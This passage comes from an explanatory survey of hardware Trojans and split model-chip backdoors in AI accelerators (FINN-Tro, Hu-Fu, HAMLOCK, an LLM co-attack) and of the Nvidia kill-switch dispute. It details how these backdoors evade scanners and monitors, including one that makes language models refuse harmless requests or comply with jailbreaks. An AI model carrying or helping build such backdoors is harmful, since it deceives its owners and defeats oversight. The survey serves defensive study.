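Simple arithmetic explains most of these figures. With periodic bias addition, four answers in five are as accurate as before, and the fifth is always "class 3", which is right about a tenth of the time. The expected accuracy on MNIST is therefore 0.8 × 92.96 + 0.2 × 10, or about 76.4%. A persistent swap causes errors in two of the ten classes, and persistent subtraction causes errors in one. An attacker can choose fairly precisely how much accuracy to remove, from 0.9 to 82.8 percentage points in these tests.

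The Trojans barely slowed the circuits. The MNIST circuit's rate fell from 737,655 images a second to 711,864 at worst, a drop of 3.5%, and the CIFAR-10 circuit's from 1,995 to 1,965. The altered MNIST circuits used up to 6.7% more lookup tables (the FPGA's small logic units) and 7.5% more flip-flops (one-bit memories) than the clean one. In the larger CIFAR-10 circuit, the increases were at most 2.5% and 4.0%. The altered circuits' power use stayed within 11 milliwatts of the clean circuits' and was often slightly lower.

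Ahmed and colleagues call this overhead very small, but it is as many as 922 extra lookup tables in the MNIST circuit. The Trojan in *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (2026), which also needs a specially prepared model, added 4 lookup tables and 6 flip-flops to a language-model circuit. Someone who knew the normal size of a FINN circuit might notice the extra lookup tables, but a user whose only copy of FINN is the compromised one has no normal size to compare with.

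Persistent bias addition acts as a kill switch because, from the Nth picture on, the network gives the same answer whatever the camera shows. The device doesn't crash or slow down, so a monitor that only checks whether the accelerator is running would not detect the failure. Unlike the kill switches alleged in some commercial AI chips, this one takes no outside command. The attacker sets N in advance and cannot trigger the failure earlier or cancel it. Reloading the circuit would presumably reset the counter, and the device would then work for another N pictures.

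### Why tests miss a counter

When N is 5, anyone running a normal accuracy test on the finished board would immediately discover the persistent versions. Ahmed and colleagues chose this value for their experiment and point out that a real attacker could choose a larger one.

Suppose the threshold is 1,048,576 inferences, which takes a 20-bit counter. A test with 10,000 images covers less than 1% of that number, and the altered circuit gives the same outputs as the clean one throughout. A camera that sends 30 frames a second reaches the threshold in about 9.7 hours. Using unusual or difficult images in the test makes no difference, since the trigger does not depend on what the images show.

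A tester could reach this threshold by running more images, which would take the CIFAR-10 circuit under nine minutes at 1,995 images a second. But each extra bit in the counter doubles the testing time and adds very little circuitry. With 32 bits, the same test would take 25 days. The camera would then need about four and a half years to reach the threshold, so the attacker has to weigh a lower risk of detection against a later attack. A counter in ordinary circuitry also loses its count when the power goes off, so a camera switched off every evening might never reach even the lower threshold.

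Simulating a circuit before it is built is much slower than running it. In *Hardware Trojan Design and Detection with Formal Verification to Deep Neural Network*, Chen, Huang and colleagues added Trojans to an MNIST circuit. The Trojans activate a set number of clock cycles after a certain sequence of inputs. Seven days of simulation with random images did not trigger them. When the researchers triggered them deliberately, one Trojan cut accuracy from 99.64% to 6.32%. Another sent the weights out of the chip without reducing accuracy, so a test could have triggered it without detecting it.

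### Comparing the circuit with a trusted reference

An owner could find FINN-Tro's additions by compiling the model with both a clean and a suspect copy of FINN and comparing the C++ code. This would not work if both copies came from the same compromised source. Comparing the power use of finished chips is less promising. Clements and Lao expect ordinary variation between chips to hide a small Trojan, and the language-model Trojan raised estimated power by only 0.07%.

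The model itself can also serve as the reference. In *EquivFusion*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) translate a model and a circuit into the same logical form and have a solver search for an input on which their outputs differ. Proving that no such input exists shows that the two always agree, which testing could not establish. In principle, this would catch a Trojan triggered by a single rare picture.

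So far, Zhu and colleagues have verified a circuit against one small neural network operation, which multiplies two pairs of 8-bit numbers and adds the products. For circuits that work over many clock cycles, the tool checks only a fixed number of cycles from the start, so it misses a malicious counter that takes longer to reach its threshold.

### Formal verification without a reference

*A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators* (Duque Antón, Müller and colleagues, 2023) avoids both the trusted reference and the long wait by comparing a circuit with a second copy of itself. Both copies receive the same inputs from some moment on, but the solver may assume any earlier history for each. If an accelerator's result depends only on the current input, their results must always match.

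A counter breaks this rule. The solver can start one copy with the counter at zero and the other with the counter one short of its threshold. The two copies then give different logits for the next picture, and the solver reports where they diverge. The length of the count doesn't matter, because the solver never has to run through a million inferences. The method detected all the Trojans with sequence or counter triggers in the accelerators on Trust-Hub, a public collection of infected designs. For timers that the inputs cannot influence, it separately lists every signal that the inputs never reach.

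This check should work on FINN-Tro because an image classifier handles each picture independently, but Ahmed and colleagues leave tests of such checkers to future work. It would probably miss Clements and Lao's Trojan, because both copies would respond to the trigger picture in the same way. It also does not suit an accelerator whose outputs legitimately depend on earlier inputs.

Chen and colleagues used formal verification differently, by writing rules about where data may flow. One rule required weights leaving the memory to pass through the convolution unit before they could reach the chip's output. The checker found all their Trojans, including the one that leaked weights, in 0.3 seconds on average, because it searches for a forbidden path and does not need to activate the trigger. Such rules cover only what the engineer thought to forbid. FINN-Tro changes the logits on their normal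 path, so finding it would take a rule about the logits' values.

All these methods examine the design, so they cannot detect what someone adds afterwards. Wu and colleagues make this point about FANCI, a tool that flags wires that almost never affect a circuit's output. FANCI checks the circuit description, but Wu and colleagues' Trojan can be added later, in the empty spaces of the finished layout.

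### Physical inspection

An inspector can look for changes made at the foundry by photographing the chip and comparing it with the layout. Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested this in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023) on four chips with 3.4 million standard cells in total. As Innovations Report's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains, they could not alter finished chips, so one team changed the design files and the other searched for the differences. The searchers found 37 of the 40 changes, including every one on the 90-, 65- and 40-nanometre chips, but missed three replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. They also raised 517 false alarms, some due to dust. Photographing one or two square millimetres of each chip took between 23 and 53 hours.

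Dorschel and colleagues later found all the changes with a better way of comparing cells, but no such comparison can detect a swap between two cells that look identical. They showed on paper that one such swap in a 28-nanometre processor design would give every program full privileges. Excluding the nine cell types that allow these swaps would mean that any swap involved cells that look different, and it made the design only 0.013% larger.

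Inspection destroys the chip, so it can cover only a sample. It also finds only differences from the layout, so it misses a Trojan that a dishonest designer or block vendor put into the layout itself. FINN-Tro is in the configuration that the user loads onto the FPGA, not in the silicon, so photographs would show a genuine chip.

### Checks at run time

The remaining option is to monitor the accelerator in use, for instance by recomputing some of its answers with the original model on a different processor. This check would soon expose a persistent FINN-Tro, although only after it had started to do harm. A periodic one could go undetected for longer. If it acts on one picture in 1,000 and the owner rechecks a random 1%, only about one picture in 100,000 is both acted on and rechecked, and even then the payload may not have changed the answer. The check would almost certainly miss a Trojan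 triggered by one special picture, and would always miss one that leaks weights without changing any answer.

Regular resets could stop a counter from reaching its threshold. The same reset that hides FINN-Tro from the compiler's check would keep it dormant in daily use. But the owner does not know the threshold and has to guess how often to reset. The reset must also clear the Trojan's counter. Reloading an FPGA's configuration should do this, but an attacker who designs a fixed chip could leave the counter unconnected to the reset line.

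Zhao and colleagues considered using oblivious RAM to defend against the memory-controller Trojan. Oblivious RAM disguises which addresses a chip reads and writes, which would prevent the Trojan from finding the input picture. They rejected it as impractical because it adds so many memory accesses, and memory traffic is already the bottleneck in these accelerators.

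## Backdoors divided between model and chip: HAMLOCK and its relatives

An attacker who can change both the model and the chip can split a backdoor between them. The model then gives correct answers on any other processor, and the circuit added to the chip can be very small.

### What scanners look for

Attackers usually create a backdoor by training a model on some pictures that carry a small mark, such as a red square, and a false label. The model then contains a complete path from the mark to the wrong answer, and scanners search for that path or its traces. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, distinguishes two main kinds of scanner.

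Trigger inversion works backwards from a model's output to find a possible trigger. Neural Cleanse, a well-known example, searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign any picture to a given class, and repeats this for every class. In a clean model, the patch normally has to be large. If nine pixels are enough for one class while the others need hundreds, that class is probably the target of a backdoor. The other kind, weight analysis, looks for statistical irregularities in the model's weights without running it. It is faster, but Reese and colleagues found that the irregularities become hard to detect in large models, where trigger inversion did better.

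Other tools examine individual inputs while the model runs. Some look for the unusual pattern of activations that a picture with a trigger may produce. STRIP blends each picture with others and checks whether its label changes. Blending soon changes the label of an ordinary picture, but a trigger keeps forcing the same class.

Language models are harder to scan because they accept so many inputs. Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner lets a model write freely, in the hope that it will repeat memorised training examples that contain the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, on a task involving insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), only one of 512 freely written texts related to the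 planted backdoor.

When a backdoor is divided between model and chip, the model alone no longer responds to the trigger with a wrong answer. The three-pixel trigger neuron described earlier outputs 0.5 for the pattern (1, 0, 1), and its outgoing weight of 40 raises the wrong class's logit from 2 to 22, above the right class's 6. An attacker could instead set that weight to zero and build a circuit into the chip that adds 20 to the wrong class's logit whenever the neuron is active. On any other processor, the logits for (1, 0, 1) would stay at 6 and 2, and trigger inversion would find nothing because the pattern no longer forces the wrong class.

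### Hu-Fu

*Hu-Fu* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2018) described an early attack of this kind. The attacker supplies both the accelerator and the software that prepares models for it, and hides a smaller network inside the weights of a larger one.

In one version, the smaller network consists of the five weights that form a cross in each 3 × 3 filter. The attacker sets the four corner weights to zero and trains the crosses to make chosen mistakes, then freezes the crosses and trains the corners until the full network answers correctly. A switch in the chip can replace the corner weights' products with zero, which leaves only the malicious network running.

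Li and colleagues trained such a network to confuse aeroplanes and cars in CIFAR-10. With the switch off, its accuracy was 91.78%, compared with 91.79% for the original. With the switch on, it labelled 95.2% of aeroplanes as cars and 90.1% of cars as aeroplanes, an average success rate of 92.6%. A version for chips that process several input channels at once reached only 70.4%. On a face-recognition dataset, the attack swapped the identities of two people every time.

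The attack needs no mark on the picture. The simplest trigger is a signal on one of the chip's pins, but sending it requires physical access to the device. Li and colleagues mention sensors and sequences of events as alternative triggers.

### A Trojan programmed after delivery

Hu-Fu requires the attacker to train the model. Chip makers often can't, because the model may not exist when they design the chip. To get around this, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues built a Trojan that stays dormant until the attacker programs it (*Evil from Within*, ACSAC 2024).

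The Trojan sits in the part of the accelerator that fetches weights from memory. Once the device is in use, the attacker copies its model, works out which weights to change and loads the replacements into the Trojan. The Trojan then compares the address of each fetch with a stored list and, when an address matches, passes on the replacement weights instead of the real ones. The model in memory never changes, so scanning it or checking its hash does not detect the attack.

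The Trojan has little storage, so the backdoor must work with very few replaced weights. Warnecke and colleagues choose the neuron that the trigger influences most, retrain only the last layer and penalise every weight change during training. They then apply the largest changes first and stop when the backdoor works often enough. With a trigger covering 6.25% of the image, their method needed seven changed weights to reach a 90% success rate, while an earlier method needed 60.

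A harsher penalty reduced the number of changed weights to two, but those two changes were so large that they ruined the attack. Accelerators usually round weights to 8 bits, and one very large weight changes how almost all the others are rounded, as happens with activations in a shared batch. The Trojan would therefore have had to replace 43,739 weights instead of two.

The researchers tested the attack on a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx, running on an FPGA. The model recognised German traffic signs, and the backdoor was meant to make it read a stop sign as a right-of-way sign. Rounding weakened the backdoor, so seven changes were no longer enough. With 30 changes, the trigger worked 78.15% of the time, and beyond 40 the rate levelled off at about 83%. Accuracy on ordinary signs was about 94%, the same as the clean model's after rounding. The Trojan enlarged the circuit by 0.24%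 and did not slow it down.

Warnecke and colleagues report that the 30 weights make up 0.069% of the model's parameters. That seems to be the share of the last layer, which has about 44,000 weights, so the share of the whole network is much smaller.

The attacker needs access twice, first to the chip's design or manufacture and later to the device, for example in a car workshop. Different people could do the two jobs. The researchers loaded the replacements by updating the FPGA's configuration, so the experiment did not include a way to program the Trojan in a finished chip.

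### HAMLOCK

*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor in which the model detects the trigger and the chip changes the answer. The simplest version alters one neuron in the first layer. For example, the trigger might cover four pixels, for which the neuron's weights are 0.5, −0.3, 0.2 and −0.4. The attacker sets all its other weights to zero, so the rest of the picture has no effect. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the largest possible weighted sum is 0.7, for the pattern 1, 0, 1, 0. Adding a bias of −0.6 makes the total positive only for patterns very close to that one.

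A defender might inspect the first layer closely, so a second version uses three neurons in three randomly chosen layers. To choose them, the attacker runs 100 sample pictures through the model with and without the trigger and looks for neurons that respond very differently to the two sets but hardly affect the model's accuracy. The attacker then adjusts the chosen neurons' incoming weights to widen the difference. The attack starts only if all three neurons are highly active.

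One small circuit monitors these neurons and needs to read only part of each activation, which is a 32-bit number with one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. For a single neuron, the sign bit can be enough, because it shows whether the sum is positive. For three neurons, the circuit compares the exponents with fixed thresholds. For example, 40 is 1.25 × 2⁵ and 1.4 is 1.4 × 2⁰, so the exponents 5 and 0 are enough to tell a very high activation from an ordinary one.

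A second circuit then increases the exponent of the target class's logit. Adding 5 to the exponent multiplies the logit by 32, which turns 2 into 64. A working design must also handle negative logits, which a larger exponent would make more negative.

Amgain and colleagues tested the attack on LeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, three image classifiers of different sizes, with a 3 × 3 square as the trigger. The ranges cover the networks used for each dataset:

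| Dataset | Largest loss of clean accuracy | Highest success rate without the Trojan | One neuron, with the Trojan | Three neurons, with the Trojan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.4 points | 0.1% | 100% | 100% |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 1.0 points | 0.2% | 100% | 96.8–97.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.8 points | 0.6% | 100% | 93.6–96.0% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 2.8 points | 0.1% | 100% | 93.0–97.0% |

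The circuits occupy 71 square micrometres for one neuron and 100 for three, in 45-nanometre technology. Their relative overhead depends on the accelerator. In the largest one, for ResNet-18, the three-neuron Trojan increased power use by 0.01% and added almost no area. In a very compact accelerator for VGG-16, it increased area by 0.10% and power use by 3.39%. These figures come from design software, not from finished chips.

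Amgain and colleagues call the Trojan practically impossible to detect, but they ran no hardware tests. They argue that random inputs would almost never trigger it and that normal variation between chips would hide its power use. The second argument is plausible if the Trojan increases power use by 0.01%, but less plausible if the increase is 3.39%.

The circuits can also combine triggers. In one test, squares in two corners caused an error every time they appeared together and never when only one was present. Adding a counter like FINN-Tro's would delay the attack.

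### How well HAMLOCK evades scanners

Neural Cleanse did not flag any of the altered models, and neither did MNTD, which uses a second model trained to tell backdoored models from clean ones. This result is weak evidence that dividing the attack between model and chip helps it evade detection, because both tools also missed DFBA, a backdoor contained entirely in the model.

Two detectors that examine single pictures, TED and IBD-PSC, give better evidence. The AUC, a common score for such detectors, is the chance that a detector rates a random triggered picture as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. TED and IBD-PSC scored 0.89 to 1.0 on DFBA and 0.47 to 0.51 on HAMLOCK. The researchers ran them on the HAMLOCK model without the altered chip, so triggered pictures got the right label and there was no misbehaviour to find.

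The researchers tried only two detectors, STRIP and BBCaL, on the complete system, where the wrong answers do appear. Neither did much better than guessing, but both were also poor at finding DFBA. The experiments therefore don't show whether a stronger detector would find HAMLOCK in a finished device.

Retraining the model did not remove the attack, because retraining corrects errors and the model itself makes none on triggered pictures. Even when the defender had real examples of the trigger, the single-neuron version still worked every time and the three-neuron version at least 89.5% of the time. Pruning removes inactive neurons, so for the single-neuron version to survive it, the attackers had to adjust the neuron to activate slightly on ordinary pictures.

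### Language models

HAMLOCK's method does not transfer directly to language models, because a trigger word can appear anywhere in a text and its context changes the activations it produces. In *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?*, from November 2026, the same group first tried a single neuron with a high activation. Strengthening the neuron's response raised the share of triggers it recognised from 79% to 98%, but also raised the share detected by WeightWatch, a tool that monitors activations, from 4.5% to 87.5%.

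The final version instead compares activations with each other, so no single activation has to be unusually high. The circuit checks up to eight pairs, for instance whether one activation in a layer is larger than another, and fires if every pair has the expected order. The attacker edits the weights slightly so that the trigger word produces this order in every pair and other words rarely do.

The payload also had to change, since raising one logit cannot produce a coherent answer. When the circuit detects the trigger, it overwrites a few activations in later layers with values outside their normal range. The attacker has edited the weights so that only these values lead to the chosen behaviour, and the model generates the rest of the answer itself.

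The tests covered three behaviours. The model refused harmless requests, expressed dislike of the topic in the prompt, or complied with harmful requests that it would normally refuse (a jailbreak). With the Trojan active, the success rates were:

| Model | Refusal | Dislike | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | not tested | 93.7% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.9% | 96.7% | 82.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 99.7% | 90.1% | 82.0% |
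| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 93.0% | 89.3% | 69.2% |
| Llama-2-70B | 91.5% | 96.0% | 78.2% |

Without the Trojan, the rates were between 0% and 13.2%, close to those for prompts without a trigger. The attack sometimes activates by accident. In the refusal test, the Trojan raised the share of ordinary requests refused from 1.7% to 5.1% for Qwen and from 2.1% to 9.2% for DeepSeek, an increase users might notice.

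The trigger can also come from the model's own answer. For example, a user might ask the model to recommend a good AI assistant, and the attack starts when the model writes "OpenAI". The circuit can detect whether the chip is reading a prompt or writing an answer, so the attacker can restrict the trigger to answers. Such triggers worked at least 99.7% of the time on Qwen and Llama-2-7B. A filter that checks only prompts would miss them.

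Trigger in the Haystack never recovered the trigger. WeightWatch did no better than guessing, although it detected every triggered prompt for BadEdit, a backdoor contained entirely in the model.

The figures given earlier, 4 extra lookup tables, 6 extra flip-flops and 0.07% more estimated power, come from an FPGA design for a model with only 260,000 weights, whereas the models in the table have at least 1.5 billion. Comparing two 32-bit numbers normally takes more than four lookup tables, so the small increase probably also reflects how the design software rearranged the rest of the circuit. The researchers note that results vary between runs.

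### Who could carry out both halves

HAMLOCK's main assumption is that one attacker controls both the model and the chip, or that two attackers cooperate. Amgain and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. In one, the victim downloads an altered model from a public site and sends it to a dishonest manufacturer to put on a chip. In the other, the victim trains a clean model and the manufacturer alters it.

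The first would be hard to arrange in advance, because the victim has to choose both the right model and the right manufacturer. According to the language-model paper, the supplier can make or revise the edits while fitting the model to the chip, so it doesn't need a partner.

But a supplier working alone gains less from dividing the attack. If nobody examines the model after the supplier has edited it, the supplier could load an ordinary backdoored model without changing the circuit. Dividing the attack helps if the owner can read the weights back from the device and scan them, but the owner could then also compare them with the original, which would reveal the edits unless the supplier had a legitimate reason to convert the weights. Dividing the attack is therefore most useful when someone scans the model before the supplier receives it and cannot read it afterwards.

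Amgain and colleagues limit their claims to custom chips for small devices and exclude commercial GPUs. If a chip runs many different models, the attacker must also control the compiler so that it assigns the altered neurons to the altered circuits. The researchers acknowledge that such attacks on AI accelerators have not been widely reported.

*Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) describes a related attack that needs no altered chip. Different GPUs add numbers in different orders and so round them differently. For a sum that should equal 1, Nvidia's A100 gave 0.99999994 and its H100 gave 0.99999905. The attacker edits a model until the two highest logits for one chosen picture are almost equal, then makes further small changes so that rounding puts one logit ahead on one GPU and the other ahead on another, which changes the model's answer.

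For almost every pair of GPUs, the attack worked in at least 94% of attempts, and the models kept a median of 99.8% of their accuracy. The victim could test the picture on a development machine and see the right answer, while the production machine got it wrong. The attack works only for pictures chosen in advance and becomes unreliable with more than four. A single step of retraining on clean data left at most 6% of the backdoors working, whereas HAMLOCK survived much more retraining.

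### Checking the model and the chip together

A defender can expose a divided backdoor by running a triggered picture on both the suspect chip and a trusted processor. HAMLOCK's model gives the right answer on the trusted processor, whereas an ordinary backdoored model gives the same wrong answer on both. Warnecke and colleagues suggest the same comparison for their Trojan, with the rounded model run in software as the reference. Möller and colleagues show that untampered chips also round differently from one another, so the defender should compare the final labels and not the exact logits.

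As with any rare trigger, it is hard to find a picture that contains it, and rechecking every picture in daily use would defeat the purpose of the accelerator. Trigger inversion could in principle run on the finished device, where the square does force the wrong class. But it normally relies on gradients, which the chip doesn't output, so the defender would have to search by trial and error. A counter or a two-part trigger would make that search even harder.

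The language-model experiments include one successful test of the complete system. BEAT, a detector for jailbreak backdoors, adds a harmful request to each prompt and checks whether the model refuses it as usual. It caught 93% of triggered prompts on Llama-2-7B and 97% on Qwen, and falsely flagged 5% of clean prompts. When the attackers delayed the payload by 32 tokens (words or parts of words), the model began with a normal refusal and BEAT caught at most 12% of triggered prompts.

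Warnecke and colleagues also propose shuffling the order in which weights reach the accelerator. Their Trojan could then no longer locate the weights it is meant to replace, but the shuffling would not reveal the Trojan to the owner.

To detect HAMLOCK, Amgain and colleagues call for design tools that compare the compiled model with the chip's layout. Such a tool could flag a connection that runs from an early neuron straight to the logits on the chip but is absent from the model. No such tool exists yet, and the owner would need access to the layout to use one.

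In Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, Swarup Bhunia, one of the researchers, recommends inspecting the finished silicon and monitoring the model's internal behaviour while it runs. The language-model attack makes monitoring harder because its trigger produces no unusually high activations. A monitor could look for the attack's key, which lies outside the normal range, but it would have to read activations inside the chip, and the supplier who planted the Trojan may have designed that part of the chip too.

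## The dispute over kill switches in Nvidia's AI chips

HAMLOCK's attacker is a supplier who secretly alters a customer's chip or model. In the dispute over Nvidia's AI chips, the suspect is the company that designs them. In July 2025, China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia over the possibility that someone could track its H20 chips and shut them down remotely. The public argument about this often runs together four different things:

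- A hidden shutdown circuit is a hardware Trojan whose payload disables the chip. The buyer doesn't know it exists.
- A declared remote shutdown also disables the chip, but the maker announces it and the buyer can take it into account.
- Location tracking shows where a chip is. It does not stop the chip from working.
- An ordinary vulnerability is a design mistake that an attacker can exploit. Nobody put it there on purpose, and the maker normally tries to fix it.

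### Military origins

The fear of hidden kill switches is older than AI accelerators. In September 2007, Israeli aircraft bombed a suspected nuclear site in Syria, and Syrian radar gave no warning. In May 2008, *The Hunt for the Kill Switch*, an article in IEEE Spectrum, reported speculation that the radar's commercial processors had contained a backdoor and that someone had activated it with a coded signal. The article also cited an anonymous US defence contractor who said that a European chip maker had built a remote kill switch into its processors. Neither claim came with technical evidence that outsiders could check.

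### From a US bill to the H20

US export rules bar Nvidia's most advanced chips from China, but smugglers get around the rules. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) puts the number of smuggled chips at tens of thousands a year. On 9 May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act to make smuggling easier to detect. Eight House members followed on 15 May with their own version, which would have required chip makers to add location-verification technology to chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

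Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who has designed chips, had earlier described a plan that went further. Tech.co's *New Bipartisan Bill Takes Aim at Nvidia Chip Smuggling* explains that the plan would also have stopped chips from booting without a proper export licence, which would be an openly declared form of shutdown. According to TechSpot, Foster said that Nvidia could already locate its high-performance GPUs because much of the technology was in the chips. Reuters reported more cautiously that the technology existed but was not widely used.

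On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with the export rules. According to a press report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), the regulator cited US experts who had revealed that Nvidia's chips "have location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology". The Chinese notice made a weaker claim. It cited the experts as calling the tracking and shutdown technologies mature, which does not mean that any particular chip contains them. The notice also mentioned the US lawmakers' demand for tracking and asked Nvidia to explain the risk of vulnerabilities and backdoors in the H20, but it named no expert and described no test.

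Nvidia replied the following week with a blog post in English and Chinese, Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. In the post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia wrote that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It distinguished hardwired controls from optional software that the user controls, such as a smartphone's "find my phone" feature. The denial therefore did not rule out tracking software that customers choose to run.

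In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. Nvidia confirmed that the software's data could indicate which country a chip is in, but would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling.

### The legal position in December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions, which would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a security mechanism on exported chips that "enables reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted". The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits at the buyer's site. These provisions do not require tracking by signal or a remote shutdown.

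The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill that month and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November, however, Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately admitted the company could build the safeguards. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026), he recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Foster's account does not establish that Nvidia already locates every chip it sells.

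On 30 November, Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the US. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that the US export-control agency uses its records in audits. Nvidia's distinction of August 2025 is harder to apply to these customers, because they know about the software but can no longer refuse it without breaking Nvidia's rules.

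Meanwhile, supporters of the Chip Security Act had been trying to attach it to the annual defence bill. China objected in July, and Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, describes the attempt as an escalation of the US-China technology rivalry. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the effort on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

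The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the text includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. The House had not yet voted on the bill, so they were still only proposed. Nvidia's rule for neoclouds is company policy, so it applies regardless of the vote.

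### How a location check works

A server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside and returns the result. The server measures how long the exchange took. The signature shows which chip answered, much as it does in attestation. S&P Global's *An Illinois Lawmaker's Plan to Block Global Chip Smuggling* (2025) describes Foster's scheme as using such cryptographic challenges, along with technology that chips already contain.

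Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the exchange takes t milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 200t kilometres in both directions together, so the chip's distance d from the server satisfies

d ≤ 100t kilometres

For example, a reply that reaches a server in Singapore after 5 milliseconds must come from within 500 kilometres. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there could not reply in less than 38 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a signal but cannot speed it up, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. A slow reply may only mean that the network is busy or the cable takes a detour. Tim Fist, a former engineer cited by TechSpot, expects the method to identify the country but not the building.

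The proof depends on the secret key, so a thief who extracted the key could have a computer in Singapore answer for a chip in Shanghai. A chip that never goes online cannot answer, which shows the server's operator only that it is missing. An inspector would have to look for it. Fleet Intelligence also uses communication delays, together with operating data from the server, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

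### What a shutdown would require

A chip with a declared shutdown function must be able to recognise a genuine order. The maker could store a public key in the chip and sign commands with the matching private key. The chip would then obey a stop command only if the signature was valid. A smuggler could defeat this design by keeping the chip offline so that the command never arrived.

Foster's plan to stop unlicensed chips from booting suggests the opposite design, a chip that works only while it holds a valid licence. With a 30-day licence, a smuggled chip would stop within 30 days of its last renewal even if it never went online again. A one-day licence would stop it sooner, but a two-day failure of the licence server would also stop every honest customer's chips. Either version needs a clock the owner cannot turn back and boot code the owner cannot replace.

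A hidden shutdown circuit needs no licence server, but it does need a trigger. A GPU receives its data through the host computer, so an outsider would have to get a secret pattern through the host's software intact. That software may alter the pattern by converting text into numbers or by resizing pictures, which was also a problem for Zhao and colleagues' memory Trojan. The pattern also has to be long enough to avoid accidental shutdowns. The H20 can read about 4 terabytes a second from memory, or 500 billion 64-bit numbers. If these were random, a particular 64-bit pattern would turn up about once in 14 months on one chip, and about every ten hours in a data centre with 1,000 chips. A 128-bit pattern would practically never turn up by chance.

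Nvidia itself could disable a chip more easily than by adding a kill switch to the circuit. It writes the firmware and drivers, so it could hide a shutdown in an update. Refusing all updates would protect an owner from that, but not from code already present at delivery.

An ordinary vulnerability can have the same effect as a kill switch if it lets an attacker crash the chip. The two differ in the designer's intent, which often can't be determined from the circuit. In 2012, Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods reported a backdoor in a military-grade FPGA that gave access to sensitive information. Later accounts described it as a software problem rather than deliberate sabotage.

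The openly announced shutdown tools for AI agents are separate from the disputed kill switches in Nvidia's chips. *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* (Lacsina, 2026) describes Nvidia's Sentry, which runs on a separate processor and stops an agent that tries to leave the boundaries set by the company running it. Sentry does not disable the GPU when it stops an agent.

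### Deterrence against the risk of capture

One argument for built-in controls is that ordinary enforcement is weak. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that the US export-control agency has very limited resources and has to track smuggled chips through many companies and countries. Audits help only if the chips are still there when the inspector arrives. Rehman points out that the March text calls for "periodic" audits but does not make them random, so a company could prepare for a visit by moving evidence elsewhere. Frequent location checks would make that harder, because the chips would also have to be in the right place between visits.

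Supporters also reject the argument that the technology is unproven. Two sources told Reuters that Google already tracks its own AI chips in its data centres for security purposes. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says that working prototypes exist on Nvidia's H100. It accuses the trade associations of creating a catch-22 by demanding validation "at a global deployment scale" before anyone may deploy the technology. These examples show that location checks can work, but Google controls its own buildings and has no reason to evade its own checks, whereas a smuggler would try to defeat them.

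Nvidia's main objection is that a built-in control creates a single point of failure. Its chips are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars, so anyone who took over a shutdown mechanism could do enormous damage. This is a serious problem for a declared shutdown mechanism, because a thief with the signing key could stop every chip that accepts it. The mechanism has to resist tampering by owners, so they could not simply delete it. The maker could reduce the risk by using different keys for different groups of chips or by requiring several people to sign each command, but both measures would make the system harder to run.

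The objection is weaker against location tracking. An attacker who took over a tracking system could learn where chips were or falsify their positions, but could not switch them off, so a hospital's scanner would keep running. Such an attack would still matter to a military customer or a company that keeps its data centres secret.

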